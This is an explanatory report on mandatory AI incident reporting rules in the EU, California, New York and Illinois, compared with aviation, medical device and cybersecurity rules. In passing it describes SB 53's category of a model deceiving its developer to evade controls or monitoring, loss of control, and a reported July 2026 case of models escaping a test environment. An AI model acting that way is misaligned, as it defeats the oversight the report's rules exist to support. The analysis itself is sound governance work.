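# What must be reported, and how fast: AI incident rules and their models in aviation, medical devices and cybersecurity

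## The parts of a reporting duty, and the rules AI lawmakers drew on

A mandatory incident reporting rule requires someone to tell a public authority about certain kinds of events within a fixed time. Since 2024, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring some AI companies to report incidents. Airlines and medical device makers had already worked under such rules for decades, so lawmakers had older rules to draw on.

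Anyone drafting such a rule has six decisions to make. One is who must report, which is difficult because the maker of a product understands it best but the user usually sees it fail. Another is the reporting threshold, which separates events the authority must hear about from those it need not. The threshold often comes with severity triggers, which are features, such as a death, that make an event reportable or shorten the time allowed. The drafter must also decide whether to require proof that the product caused the harm or only a reasonable possibility that it did. Because proof may take months, requiring it tends to produce late reports or none.

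A reporting deadline means little without the awareness point, the moment from which the deadline runs. This may be when someone discovers the event or when someone reasonably believes it happened. A report due 72 hours after a late awareness point can arrive later than one due 15 days after an early one. The last part of a reporting duty is the office that receives the report. It matters a good deal whether that office can investigate, recall a product or send help, or can only file the report.

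### What the older rules are for

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), governs the investigation of aircraft accidents. The sole objective of these investigations is to prevent further accidents and incidents, expressly not to apportion blame or liability. The state where an accident happens is responsible for reporting it. It notifies the states that registered, designed and built the aircraft, the operator's state and, for all but light aircraft, ICAO, so that the right people can join the investigation.

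All of that begins after an accident, whereas EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, covers unusual events that have not led to one. Pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers must personally report these events, normally through their employer, who passes the reports to the national authority. People do not readily report their own mistakes to someone who can punish them, so the regulation protects reporters, except in cases of wilful misconduct or the most reckless behaviour.

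Medical device rules serve another purpose, which is to find faulty products already on the market. The two relevant here are the FDA device reporting rule (21 CFR Part 803) in the United States and the EU device regulation (Regulation (EU) 2017/745). Both place most of the duty on manufacturers, and the American rule also covers importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals and nursing homes. A doctor often cannot tell whether a pump or the disease killed a patient, and under both rules a possible causal link is enough to require a report.

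CIRCIA, the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, puts the reporting duty on the victim. A hospital or water utility under attack would report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which could then help it and warn others. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) quotes the agency's Chris Butera on warning others: "one organization's detection is another's protection".

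Most of that is still a plan. Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, after attacks such as SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline had raised doubts about relying on voluntary reports, but the duty begins only when CISA's implementing rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed the statutory deadline of October 2025. By July 2026 the rule was expected in September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The final rule went to the White House on 1 October and was still under review on 10 November, Mascellino reported. On that date only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA, and the 72-hour duty did not yet bind private companies, although many compliance briefings describe it in the present tense.

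The White House review can take up to 90 days, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026), so it could last until 30 December. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, notes that the White House has cleared many rules within a few weeks. The final text is not public, so nobody outside government can tell how far CISA has changed the proposal.

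### Why a threshold does not travel well

If an infusion pump's software sets a dose ten times too high and a nurse notices before pressing start, the event is a near miss, meaning it could have caused serious harm but did not. A regulator looking for faulty pumps wants to hear about it because the next nurse may not notice the error. But there is no accident for an investigator to study and no attacker for CISA to warn others about. If criminals lock the same hospital's billing system, no patient is harmed and no device is defective, but the attack is urgent for CISA because the same gang may try another hospital that night.

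The number of reports needed also depends on their use. A team that spends a year investigating each accident needs a few detailed reports, while an analyst looking for patterns needs thousands, most of them routine. According to Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies that commented on the proposed CIRCIA rule feared a definition so broad that it "would flood CISA with low-impact reporting". That is a serious objection for an office that has to respond quickly, but an aviation database of minor occurrences is largely meant to collect such reports.

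One of the eight principles in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) is that policymakers should state clearly what outcome they want, design the threshold to fit it, and be ready to replace the measure itself if it stops working. This is harder when a rule has several purposes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* lists four for the EU's rule on high-risk AI systems: early warning, accountability for providers, timely corrective action and public trust. A threshold set at serious harm that has already happened serves accountability fairly well, but it suits early warning poorly, at least for the first victim, because no report is due until that person has been harmed.

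### Who must report under the AI laws

The EU AI Act has two reporting tracks. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, meaning AI in uses that lawmakers consider risky. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples. Article 55 covers systemic-risk models, which are the most capable general-purpose models, regardless of how they are used. Both tracks require reporting of a "serious incident". The three American state laws apply to developers of frontier models, who must report a "critical safety incident".

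| Rule | Who must report | From when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 August 2026 on paper; in practice not before 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of systemic-risk models | 2 August 2025, with time until 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | 1 January 2026 |
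| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |

California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must also take reports from members of the public. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, reports go to the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, and "as appropriate" to national authorities, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission issued a form for these reports on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

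### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The EU changed the timetable for Article 73 days before the article was due to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The technical standards and national authorities were late, and lawmakers did not want companies to have to comply with requirements that nobody had yet spelled out. The Commission had proposed a start date that depended on the standards being ready, but Parliament and Council preferred fixed dates.

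The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which set out how systems are classified as high-risk and the main duties that follow. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as lifts or toys. Article 73, in Chapter IX, is not among the postponed provisions, so it still applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026.

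That start date probably has no practical effect yet. Only providers of high-risk AI systems must report under Article 73, and a system becomes high-risk through Article 6, which is in the postponed Section 1. Even if the list of risky uses in Annex III were enough to make a hiring tool high-risk without Article 6, the amended Article 111(2) would lead to the same result. Under it, the Act applies to high-risk systems that reached the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Every hiring tool on sale today will therefore count as an old system in December 2027, and its provider owes no report in the meantime. Only a court could settle the point for good, but it is hard to construct a case in which Article 73 requires a report before December 2027.

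Article 111(2) can also exempt systems for longer than its dates suggest. In the recitals, Parliament and Council explain that if a single unit was lawfully on the market before the date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too, as long as the design stays the same. A vendor who launches a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and then leaves it unchanged could stay outside incident reporting indefinitely. Only systems intended for public authorities face a final date, 2 August 2030. It is unclear how many vendors can leave an AI product unchanged for years, and much depends on what regulators come to treat as a significant change.

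Two smaller amendments affect where reports will go. Providers normally report under Article 73 to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. Under the first amendment, reports will go to the AI Office instead if the same company or corporate group made both the system and the general-purpose model under it, or if the AI is built into one of the largest online platforms or search engines. This amendment has exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, police, border control, banks and courts. The second amendment takes machinery out of the Article 73 system and requires the Commission to write an equivalent into the machinery rules by August 2028.

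For now, Article 55 is the EU's working reporting track. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the AI Office about a July 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test environment. OpenAI may have been reporting under Article 55, since the same office receives those reports.

### How much the AI rules borrowed

Similar rules don't always come from a shared source. Two drafters facing the same problem may both choose a 72-hour deadline, so it helps to separate borrowing that officials have acknowledged from borrowing that a reader can only infer.

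The clearest acknowledgement of borrowing is a footnote in the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73. It is attached to a list of what counts as serious harm to health, including life-threatening illness, impairment of a body function, a longer hospital stay and foetal distress. The footnote reads "Inspired by MDCG 2023-3 Rev. 2", which is EU guidance on reporting incidents with medical devices. This shows where the list came from, but the Commission wrote it after the Act had passed, so it is better evidence of where officials looked when they had to explain the law than of what legislators had in mind. The guidance is also still a draft. The Commission opened a consultation on it on 26 September 2025, already later than planned, and had not published a final version by September 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

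Elsewhere, the drafters linked the AI rules to older ones without copying them. The Act defines critical infrastructure by reference to an existing directive. Under Article 73, providers of AI medical devices report only breaches of fundamental-rights law, since device rules already cover deaths and injuries. The draft guidance also treats a severe disruption that a provider has reported under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, as a serious incident under the AI Act if an AI system caused the disruption and it is irreversible.

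The reporting deadlines in Article 73 of the EU AI Act closely match those in the EU device regulation. The device regulation gives manufacturers 15 days to report an ordinary serious incident, 10 for a death and 2 for a serious public health threat. Article 73 gives providers 15 days, 10 for a death and 2 for the most disruptive cases. The similarity strongly suggests that lawmakers drew on the device regulation, but this remains an inference, as the draft guidance has no footnote about it.

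It can also be unclear who borrowed from whom. The European Commission aims to align incident monitoring with the framework of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that publishes common definitions for AI policy, and the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident matches the Act's nearly phrase for phrase. But the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act already had much of that wording, three years before the OECD published its definition. The OECD may well have taken the wording from the EU, which then took it back from the OECD.

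The sources of California's law are easier to trace. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the California Report in September 2024, and Bommasani and colleagues delivered it in June 2025 with a chapter on "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine. The California Report draws on experience in other fields to argue that even perfect safety policies will not prevent every bad outcome, so the state needs to learn about harms after release. It adds that existing regulators could often act on what adverse event reports reveal, without new AI powers. It declines to back any particular bill, but in the findings at the head of SB 53, legislators credit the working group behind the report and repeat its sentence on monitoring AI after deployment almost word for word, replacing "adverse event reporting" with "incident reporting". When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025, she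 presented it as building on California's.

New York's 72-hour deadline is weaker evidence of its source. CIRCIA, NIS2 and the EU's data protection law all include a 72-hour deadline, so we can't tell from the deadline alone which of them New York drew on.

The legal texts show the least influence from aviation. The Commission's form for systemic-risk models comes with an assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes, which is similar in spirit to Annex 13. But the FDA device reporting rule has a similar disclaimer, so the assurance could as easily have come from there. The Commission also lists "clear accountability for providers" among the aims of Article 73, which is nearly the opposite of an air accident investigator's starting point.

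## Deciding which events must be reported

A reporting threshold can depend on harm, on danger or on a list of event types. Under a harm threshold, a company reports once someone has died or something valuable has broken. A danger threshold also covers faults and near misses that could have caused such harm. A list names events that a company must report whenever they happen, such as a bird strike or an aborted take-off.

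Harm is the easiest trigger to recognise and the hardest to dispute afterwards. It also keeps the number of reports down, but someone has to get hurt first. A danger threshold gives earlier warning, but someone must estimate what might have happened, and that person usually works for the company that would rather not file. A list removes most of the guesswork, since a mechanic can look up a cracked part without estimating any probabilities. However, drafters can only write a good list if they know which small events tend to come before disasters, and a young industry has little of that knowledge.

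### The older definitions

Aviation uses all three. Annex 13 begins with harm. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004), the UK text of its definitions, defines an accident as an event between boarding and disembarking in which a person dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft sustains structural damage that would normally need major repair, or the aircraft goes missing. An injury is serious if it leads to a hospital stay of more than 48 hours that begins within seven days, or if it involves any fracture other than a simple one of the fingers, toes or nose. Small dents, damaged tyres and the failure of a single engine do not count as accidents.

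An aviation serious incident is an event whose circumstances indicate "a high probability of an accident". Examples include a near collision that called for an avoiding manoeuvre and any cabin fire, even one that the crew put out. According to a note in Annex 13, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Serious Incident*, the difference from an accident "lies only in the result". Hong Kong's air accident investigators, the AAIA, judge the probability by working out the most credible way the event could have got worse and then checking which defences remained to prevent that. If few or none remained, they consider the probability high.

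Aviation's incident reporting rules took decades to develop. According to the amendment table in ICAO's *Annex 13*, the first edition dates from 1951. ICAO added provisions on notifying incidents in 1972 and specific provisions on notifying and investigating serious incidents in 1994.

EU law lists the aviation events that must be reported. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) defines an "occurrence" as a safety-related event that endangers people or aircraft, or could do so "if not corrected or addressed". Reporting is mandatory for categories of occurrence that may pose a significant risk, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) sets out in several annexes. They include any rejected take-off, bird strikes, any use of oxygen by the crew, and the loss of a backup system. Another entry, which could almost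 come from an AI law, covers a crew misinterpreting the mode of the aircraft's automation. It applies only if the mistake endangered someone or could have done, so the list still leaves some room for judgement.

The FDA's device reporting rule has had three triggers since December 1984: death, serious injury and malfunction. The summary *21 CFR Part 803* defines a malfunction as a failure to meet specifications or otherwise perform as intended. According to the eCFR, an online edition of US federal regulations, a malfunction must be reported if a recurrence, in that device or a similar one, would be "likely" to play a part in someone's death or serious injury. "Likely" can be a low bar, and UTMB's *Medical Device Failure or Malfunction Policy Term Definition*, from a Texas university hospital system, requires only that the chance of death or serious injury "is not remote". The infusion pump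 that set a tenfold dose would clearly qualify, even though the nurse caught the error.

The wording of the EU device regulation has much the same effect. It defines serious incidents as those that "led, might have led or might lead" to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat.

CISA's 2024 proposal for CIRCIA instead considers harm to the victim's systems and operations. According to Covington's summary, a cyber incident would be "substantial" if it had any one of four effects: a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability; a serious impact on safety and resilience; a significant operational disruption; or a significant compromise through a third party. An incident could qualify even if the affected computers ran nothing critical.

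### The four harms in the EU AI Act

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction in one, is serious if it "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four harms:

- (a) the death of a person, or serious damage to someone's health
- (b) a disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- (c) a breach of duties under EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights
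- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported "broad industry criticism" of how vague these terms are. The fullest attempt to explain them is the European Commission's draft guidance, which covers only high-risk AI systems.

The draft guidance interprets "indirectly" broadly, to include harm that would probably not have happened without the AI system, even where a human made the final decision. Examples are a system that misreads a scan and leads a doctor to the wrong treatment, and a CV filter that rejects strong candidates because of their gender before a recruiter sees them. The European Commission would exclude harm caused by users' unexpected errors, but not by misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen. The FDA rule, however, as reproduced by LegalFix, expressly includes user error. That seems wiser, because when many nurses make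 the same mistake with a pump, the pump probably contributes to it.

The draft guidance sets a lower threshold for harm to health than the American device rule. A temporary impairment of a body function can be enough, whereas the FDA's definition of serious injury requires a life-threatening injury, permanent damage, or treatment to prevent such damage.

For infrastructure, "serious" excludes little, because disruption of social and economic activities can satisfy it. "Irreversible" excludes far more. The European Commission's indicators are:

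- a need to rebuild physical infrastructure or replace specialised equipment that is not readily available
- contamination of water, soil or air
- the permanent loss of essential records, such as patient data
- the loss of a substation, rail junction or similar node that would take years to replace
- the loss of a satellite

The European Commission's reading of fundamental rights is the most contestable. Lawmakers put "serious" before the other harms but left it out here. The Commission's draft guidance in effect adds it, so that infringements are reportable only if they significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". The Commission reasons that Article 73 concerns only serious incidents. But Article 3(49) defines a serious incident, so the argument is close to circular, and a court might well reject it. Lawmakers could easily have added the word, since the OECD's definition requires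 a "serious" violation. Still, without some limit, a single unlawful rejection letter would count as a serious incident, just as a death does. The draft guidance is also a little inconsistent, since its examples of indirect harm include a single person who wrongly fails a credit check and loses a loan.

Under the draft guidance, property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The damage should "in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price", but this is only a minimum. A €2,500 scrape on a €40,000 car exceeds it, at just over 6%, but the owner can still drive the car. Because the minimum is a percentage, a large loss can fall below it if the property is expensive. Damage of €400,000 to a €10 million warehouse is only 4% and falls short, while a ruined €300 phone passes. Other factors, such as the effect on people's livelihoods, may correct for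 this.

On the environment, the draft guidance mostly refers to existing directives on environmental liability and crime, and its list of examples ends in a bracketed ellipsis.

### California's critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four categories of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
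2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

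On an ordinary reading of these conditions, if a frontier model's bad medical advice killed a hundred people, that would not be a critical safety incident, because bad advice is none of the three. Theft of model weights is not reportable either until somebody gets hurt. But the third category has no minimum number of victims, so one injured person is enough. Whether such an injury must be reported then depends largely on the meaning of "loss of control", which SB 53 does not define.

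New York's final law adopts California's definition (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). An earlier version of the law used a threshold of 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.

### What the AI laws kept and what they dropped

| Older trigger | EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury (Annex 13, FDA) | Kept | Kept only for certain causes, such as loss of control |
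| Major property damage (Annex 13) | Kept, if serious | Only above $1 billion, and only for certain causes |
| Malfunction that could kill or injure if it recurred (FDA) | Dropped | Dropped |
| Near miss (Annex 13, EU device regulation) | Dropped | Dropped, except for some deception by a model |
| Listed event, harmful or not (Regulation 376/2014) | Dropped | Dropped |
| Security breach without further harm (CIRCIA proposal) | Dropped | Dropped |

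The AI Act kept the word "malfunctioning", but it requires a report only if the malfunction leads to one of the four harms. The European Commission describes a malfunction much as the FDA does, as a system not performing as intended or not reaching its stated performance. Article 3(49) has no counterpart to the phrase "might have led or might lead" in the EU device regulation. If lawmakers worked from that regulation, as the matching deadlines suggest, they dropped the phrase.

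Article 73 of the AI Act sets a shorter reporting deadline for a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in several member states. But the European Commission reads this as covering only events that are already serious incidents, which removes most of the effect of "likely". The OECD calls events that could cause harm "AI hazards", and Article 73 does not require anyone to report them. Bastians and Herbosch consider OpenAI's July 2026 incident reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be.

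California's fourth category is the main exception, and Sidhu and colleagues single it out as covering events before any harm. But it is narrow, and would not cover a model that broke into an outside system without deceiving its developer. This fits poorly with the California Legislature's finding in SB 53 that timely reports keep authorities informed of "emerging risks to public safety". Large developers must also regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which fills part of the gap. However, those summaries describe what the developer thinks could go wrong and need not mention every near miss.

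### A six-hour power cut

Suppose a European grid operator uses an AI system to balance supply and demand for a region of a million people. One January evening, the system misreads a sensor and disconnects several substations, leaving the region without power for six hours. Engineers then reconnect the substations and find the equipment undamaged, and by luck nobody is harmed.

This example assumes that the system is a high-risk AI system and that Article 73 is fully in effect. The power cut disrupts critical infrastructure, and most people would call it serious, but it is not irreversible because none of the European Commission's indicators is present. The draft guidance recommends an initial report when it is still unclear whether a disruption is irreversible, but here this is clear by midnight. The provider therefore does not have to report the power cut under point (b).

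Suppose the same error burns out a large transformer. If a replacement takes two years to arrive, the disruption is probably irreversible and the provider must report it. If the operator has a spare, the disruption probably isn't irreversible. The duty to report therefore depends on the operator's spare parts, even though the software fault and the danger to every other grid that uses the system are the same in both cases.

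The other harms could still make the event reportable. If a patient's home ventilator stopped and the patient died, point (a) would apply, because indirect causation is enough. Under point (d), spoiled food alone could make the blackout a serious incident, though that would be an odd result. Food that spoils in a freezer has lost its whole value and can't be eaten, so on a literal reading it passes both property tests in the draft guidance. The Commission also wants scale and monetary value taken into account, and the total loss across a million freezers would be large.

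If the same thing happened in California, SB 53 would apply only if the system ran on a frontier model. Even then, misreading a sensor is not deception, and on most readings it is not loss of control. The power cut would not be reportable, even if it killed a hundred people, unless the model was also doing one of the three things in the definition of catastrophic risk.

Under the proposed CIRCIA rule, six hours without power would very likely be a significant operational disruption, even though the power came back. It is harder to say whether the outage would be a cyber incident. Once the rule took effect, the utility would have to report the outage if an intruder had fed the system false sensor data, but probably not if the system simply made a mistake.

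A European authority might still learn of the event through NIS2, which covers incidents that have caused or could cause severe operational disruption, whether or not it is irreversible. But the grid operator would file that report, and it would go to a cybersecurity authority. The provider, which knows who else uses the system, would not have to report under Article 73. An FDA-style malfunction trigger would require the provider to consider what could happen if the malfunction recurred. Another winter blackout for a million people could easily kill someone, so the provider would have to report.

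### How many reports are too many

Opponents of low thresholds mostly argue that trivial reports would overwhelm the authority. Covington reports that several speakers at CISA's June 2026 town halls said the proposed CIRCIA definition would cause overreporting. CISA promised no changes but repeatedly asked for specific language and objective criteria. It had already invited examples of incidents that should not count as "substantial", as *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* notes. The European Commission defends its own narrow readings on similar grounds, arguing that without a filter for seriousness, authorities would receive information about incidents they don't need to act on or even know about.

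The companies making this argument would have to write the reports, and neither law firm's account estimates how many there would be. Still, the worry is reasonable for AI. The draft guidance lists misclassifications and temporary downtime as examples of incidents or malfunctions, and any widely used AI system misclassifies something every day, so reporting every case would produce more reports than anyone could use.

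The argument for reporting near misses is that they can reveal a fault before it causes harm. In the recitals to Regulation 376/2014, the European Parliament and Council state that smaller incidents and deficiencies often precede accidents, and that purely reactive systems are "of limited use" for further improvement. If only harmful events must be reported, the timing of the first report depends partly on luck. A fault that injures someone one time in fifty will occur fifty times, on average, before the authority hears of it. Sidhu and colleagues write that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, but that no widely adopted system does this for AI.

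Aviation authorities handle the volume of reports by sorting them after they arrive. Airlines and other organisations first analyse their own occurrences. A common European risk classification then helps authorities pick out the urgent ones, and the rest still go into a central database where analysts can look for patterns. Operators of simpler aircraft have a shorter list of events they must report, and anything outside the mandatory rules can be reported voluntarily. This takes staff and money, and an office without analysts would learn little from the same reports.

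It also needs agreement on what a near miss is. Air traffic controllers have prescribed minimum distances between aircraft, so they can measure whether two came too close, but AI has no comparable standard. Sidhu and colleagues list as open questions where a near miss begins and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The second question greatly affects the number of reports, because one faulty update can reach millions of users at once. A drafter could avoid many of those reports by requiring one for each dangerous fault, with a count of how often it occurred, instead of one for each failure.

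A lower reporting threshold helps only if someone notices the event. In a study, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, of failures in generative AI cloud services, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Near misses leave no victim to complain, so companies that rely on complaints will overlook many of them.

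## Setting the deadline and the moment it starts

The reporting period cannot start until somebody notices the event. The due date then depends on when the law treats the reporting party as aware of the event and how many hours or days it allows from that point.

Suppose an engineer sees an odd log entry on 1 March, her team comes to suspect a serious incident on 8 March, and the company's lawyers conclude on 29 March that it was one. A 72-hour deadline ends on 11 March if it runs from the suspicion, but on 1 April if it runs from the lawyers' conclusion. Even a 15-day deadline that runs from the suspicion would end sooner, on 23 March. The company could also push back a deadline that runs from the lawyers' conclusion by having them meet later.

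An early awareness point removes that freedom, but three days after first suspecting an incident, a company may not know the cause, the number of victims or even whether the event meets the reporting threshold. An authority that demanded a complete report then would get guesses, or would encourage companies to delay acknowledging their suspicions. A short deadline with an early awareness point therefore needs staged reporting, in which a brief first notice meets the deadline and fuller reports follow as facts become known.

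### The older clocks

Annex 13 requires the state where an aircraft crashed to notify the other states involved with a minimum of delay, even if details are missing, but it sets no limit in hours. A preliminary report is due within 30 days and a final report, if possible, within twelve months. The rule doesn't need to define carefully when a state becomes aware of a crash, because a crash is hard to overlook.

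Regulation 376/2014 sets two deadlines for smaller aviation events, which are easier to miss. A pilot or mechanic must report an occurrence within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, and the employer must then tell the authority within 72 hours of learning of it. If the employer's analysis finds a safety risk, it should send the authority preliminary results within 30 days and final results, in principle, within three months.

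The FDA device reporting rule gives manufacturers 30 calendar days to report an event. Under eCFR's *§ 803.53*, they have only 5 work days if the event calls for remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked in writing for faster reports. Manufacturers must also send a supplemental report when they get information that was missing from the first one, according to the regulation's text as reposted on CustomsMobile.

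The FDA also defines whose knowledge starts the clock. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), a manufacturer becomes aware when any employee has information that reasonably suggests a reportable event, so the 30 days start when a sales representative hears of a death from a surgeon. The 5-day clock starts only when certain managers, or staff who handle such reports, learn, possibly from a trend in the complaint data, that remedial action is needed.

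CIRCIA's reporting duty is not yet in force because CISA has not issued its final rule. It would require victims to report a covered cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The ransom deadline is much easier to apply because a payment has an exact time and victims know whether they made one. Victims would also have to supplement their reports when substantial new information emerged.

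### The AI clocks

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report an incident immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The limits of 15 days for ordinary cases, 10 for a death, and 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure are maximums, so a provider that confirms the link on day 3 and files on day 15 is late. After a death, the provider must report immediately even if it only suspects a link.

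The outer limits run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The deployer is the organisation using the system, and Article 73 doesn't specify when its knowledge counts. On the strictest reading, a provider that hears from a deployer twelve days after the deployer noticed the harm has three days left. Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers immediately, but a provider can do little if a deployer fails to do so.

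Article 73 also sets a deadline for the authority, which must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. The three American state laws require the receiving office to review reports but set no deadline for the review.

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to report "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it, which act legal lists as 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for the other harms. The period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. After the first report, the company must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The first report covers basics such as dates, victims and the chain of events, with a note of anything still unknown. The root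 cause analysis can come later.

If the reporting deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, the company has an incentive not to look for incidents. The Code partly corrects for this. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, signatories must monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and must give users and other outsiders a way to report incidents.

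California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. "Discovering" could mean learning of the event or concluding that it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a developer under pressure will prefer the second reading because it allows more time.

New York and Illinois both give developers 72 hours to report an incident, but they differ on when the clock starts. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, it starts when a developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) has the same wording but adds an alternative, 72 hours from "a determination" that an incident has occurred. Because only "or" joins the two, a developer might argue that it can wait for its own formal determination,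 but that reading is weak because it would make the reasonable belief clause almost redundant. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, a law firm summary, mentions only the determination, so a compliance officer who relied on it could easily file late.

All three state laws also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In New York and Illinois, these reporting duties apply to every frontier developer, including those below the $500 million revenue threshold for many of the other duties.

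| Rule | Awareness point | First report due | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex 13 | None separate from the event | With a minimum of delay | Preliminary report in 30 days; final in 12 months if possible |
| Regulation 376/2014 | Individual becomes aware, then employer | 72 hours for each | If there is a safety risk, preliminary analysis in 30 days and final in 3 months |
| FDA device reporting rule | Any employee has information reasonably suggesting a reportable event; certain staff for urgent action | 30 calendar days; 5 work days if urgent action is needed or the FDA asks | Supplemental reports, mandatory |
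| EU device regulation, Article 87 | Manufacturer becomes aware | 15 days; 10 for a death or unanticipated serious deterioration in health; 2 for a serious public health threat | Complete report if the first was incomplete |
| CIRCIA (not yet binding) | Victim reasonably believes an incident occurred, or pays a ransom | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Supplemental reports, mandatory |
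| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider or, where applicable, deployer becomes aware | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Complete report if the first was incomplete |
| Code of Practice | Company becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | Updates every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| California SB 53 | Developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk | Amended report, optional |
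| New York RAISE Act | Developer determines an incident occurred, or learns facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | Amended report, optional |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer learns facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | Amended report, optional |

### How close the likeness is

Article 73 resembles Article 87 of the EU device regulation in its wording as well as its deadlines. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) allows a manufacturer, "where necessary to ensure timely reporting", to submit an incomplete initial report and complete it later. Article 73 has the same sentence, with "provider" in place of "manufacturer" and a mention of the deployer. The shared wording is unlikely to be a coincidence, although neither text cites a source.

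The AI and medical device rules both have 15-day and 10-day tiers, but the tiers differ in what they require. In the 15-day tier, a device manufacturer must report immediately once a causal link is "reasonably possible", whereas an AI provider may wait for a "reasonable likelihood", which sounds like a higher bar. The 10-day tier covers deaths and unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health for devices, but only deaths for AI, so the provider of an AI system that unexpectedly leaves someone paralysed has 15 days.

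The 2-day tiers have only the number in common, since public health threats do not appear in the AI version.

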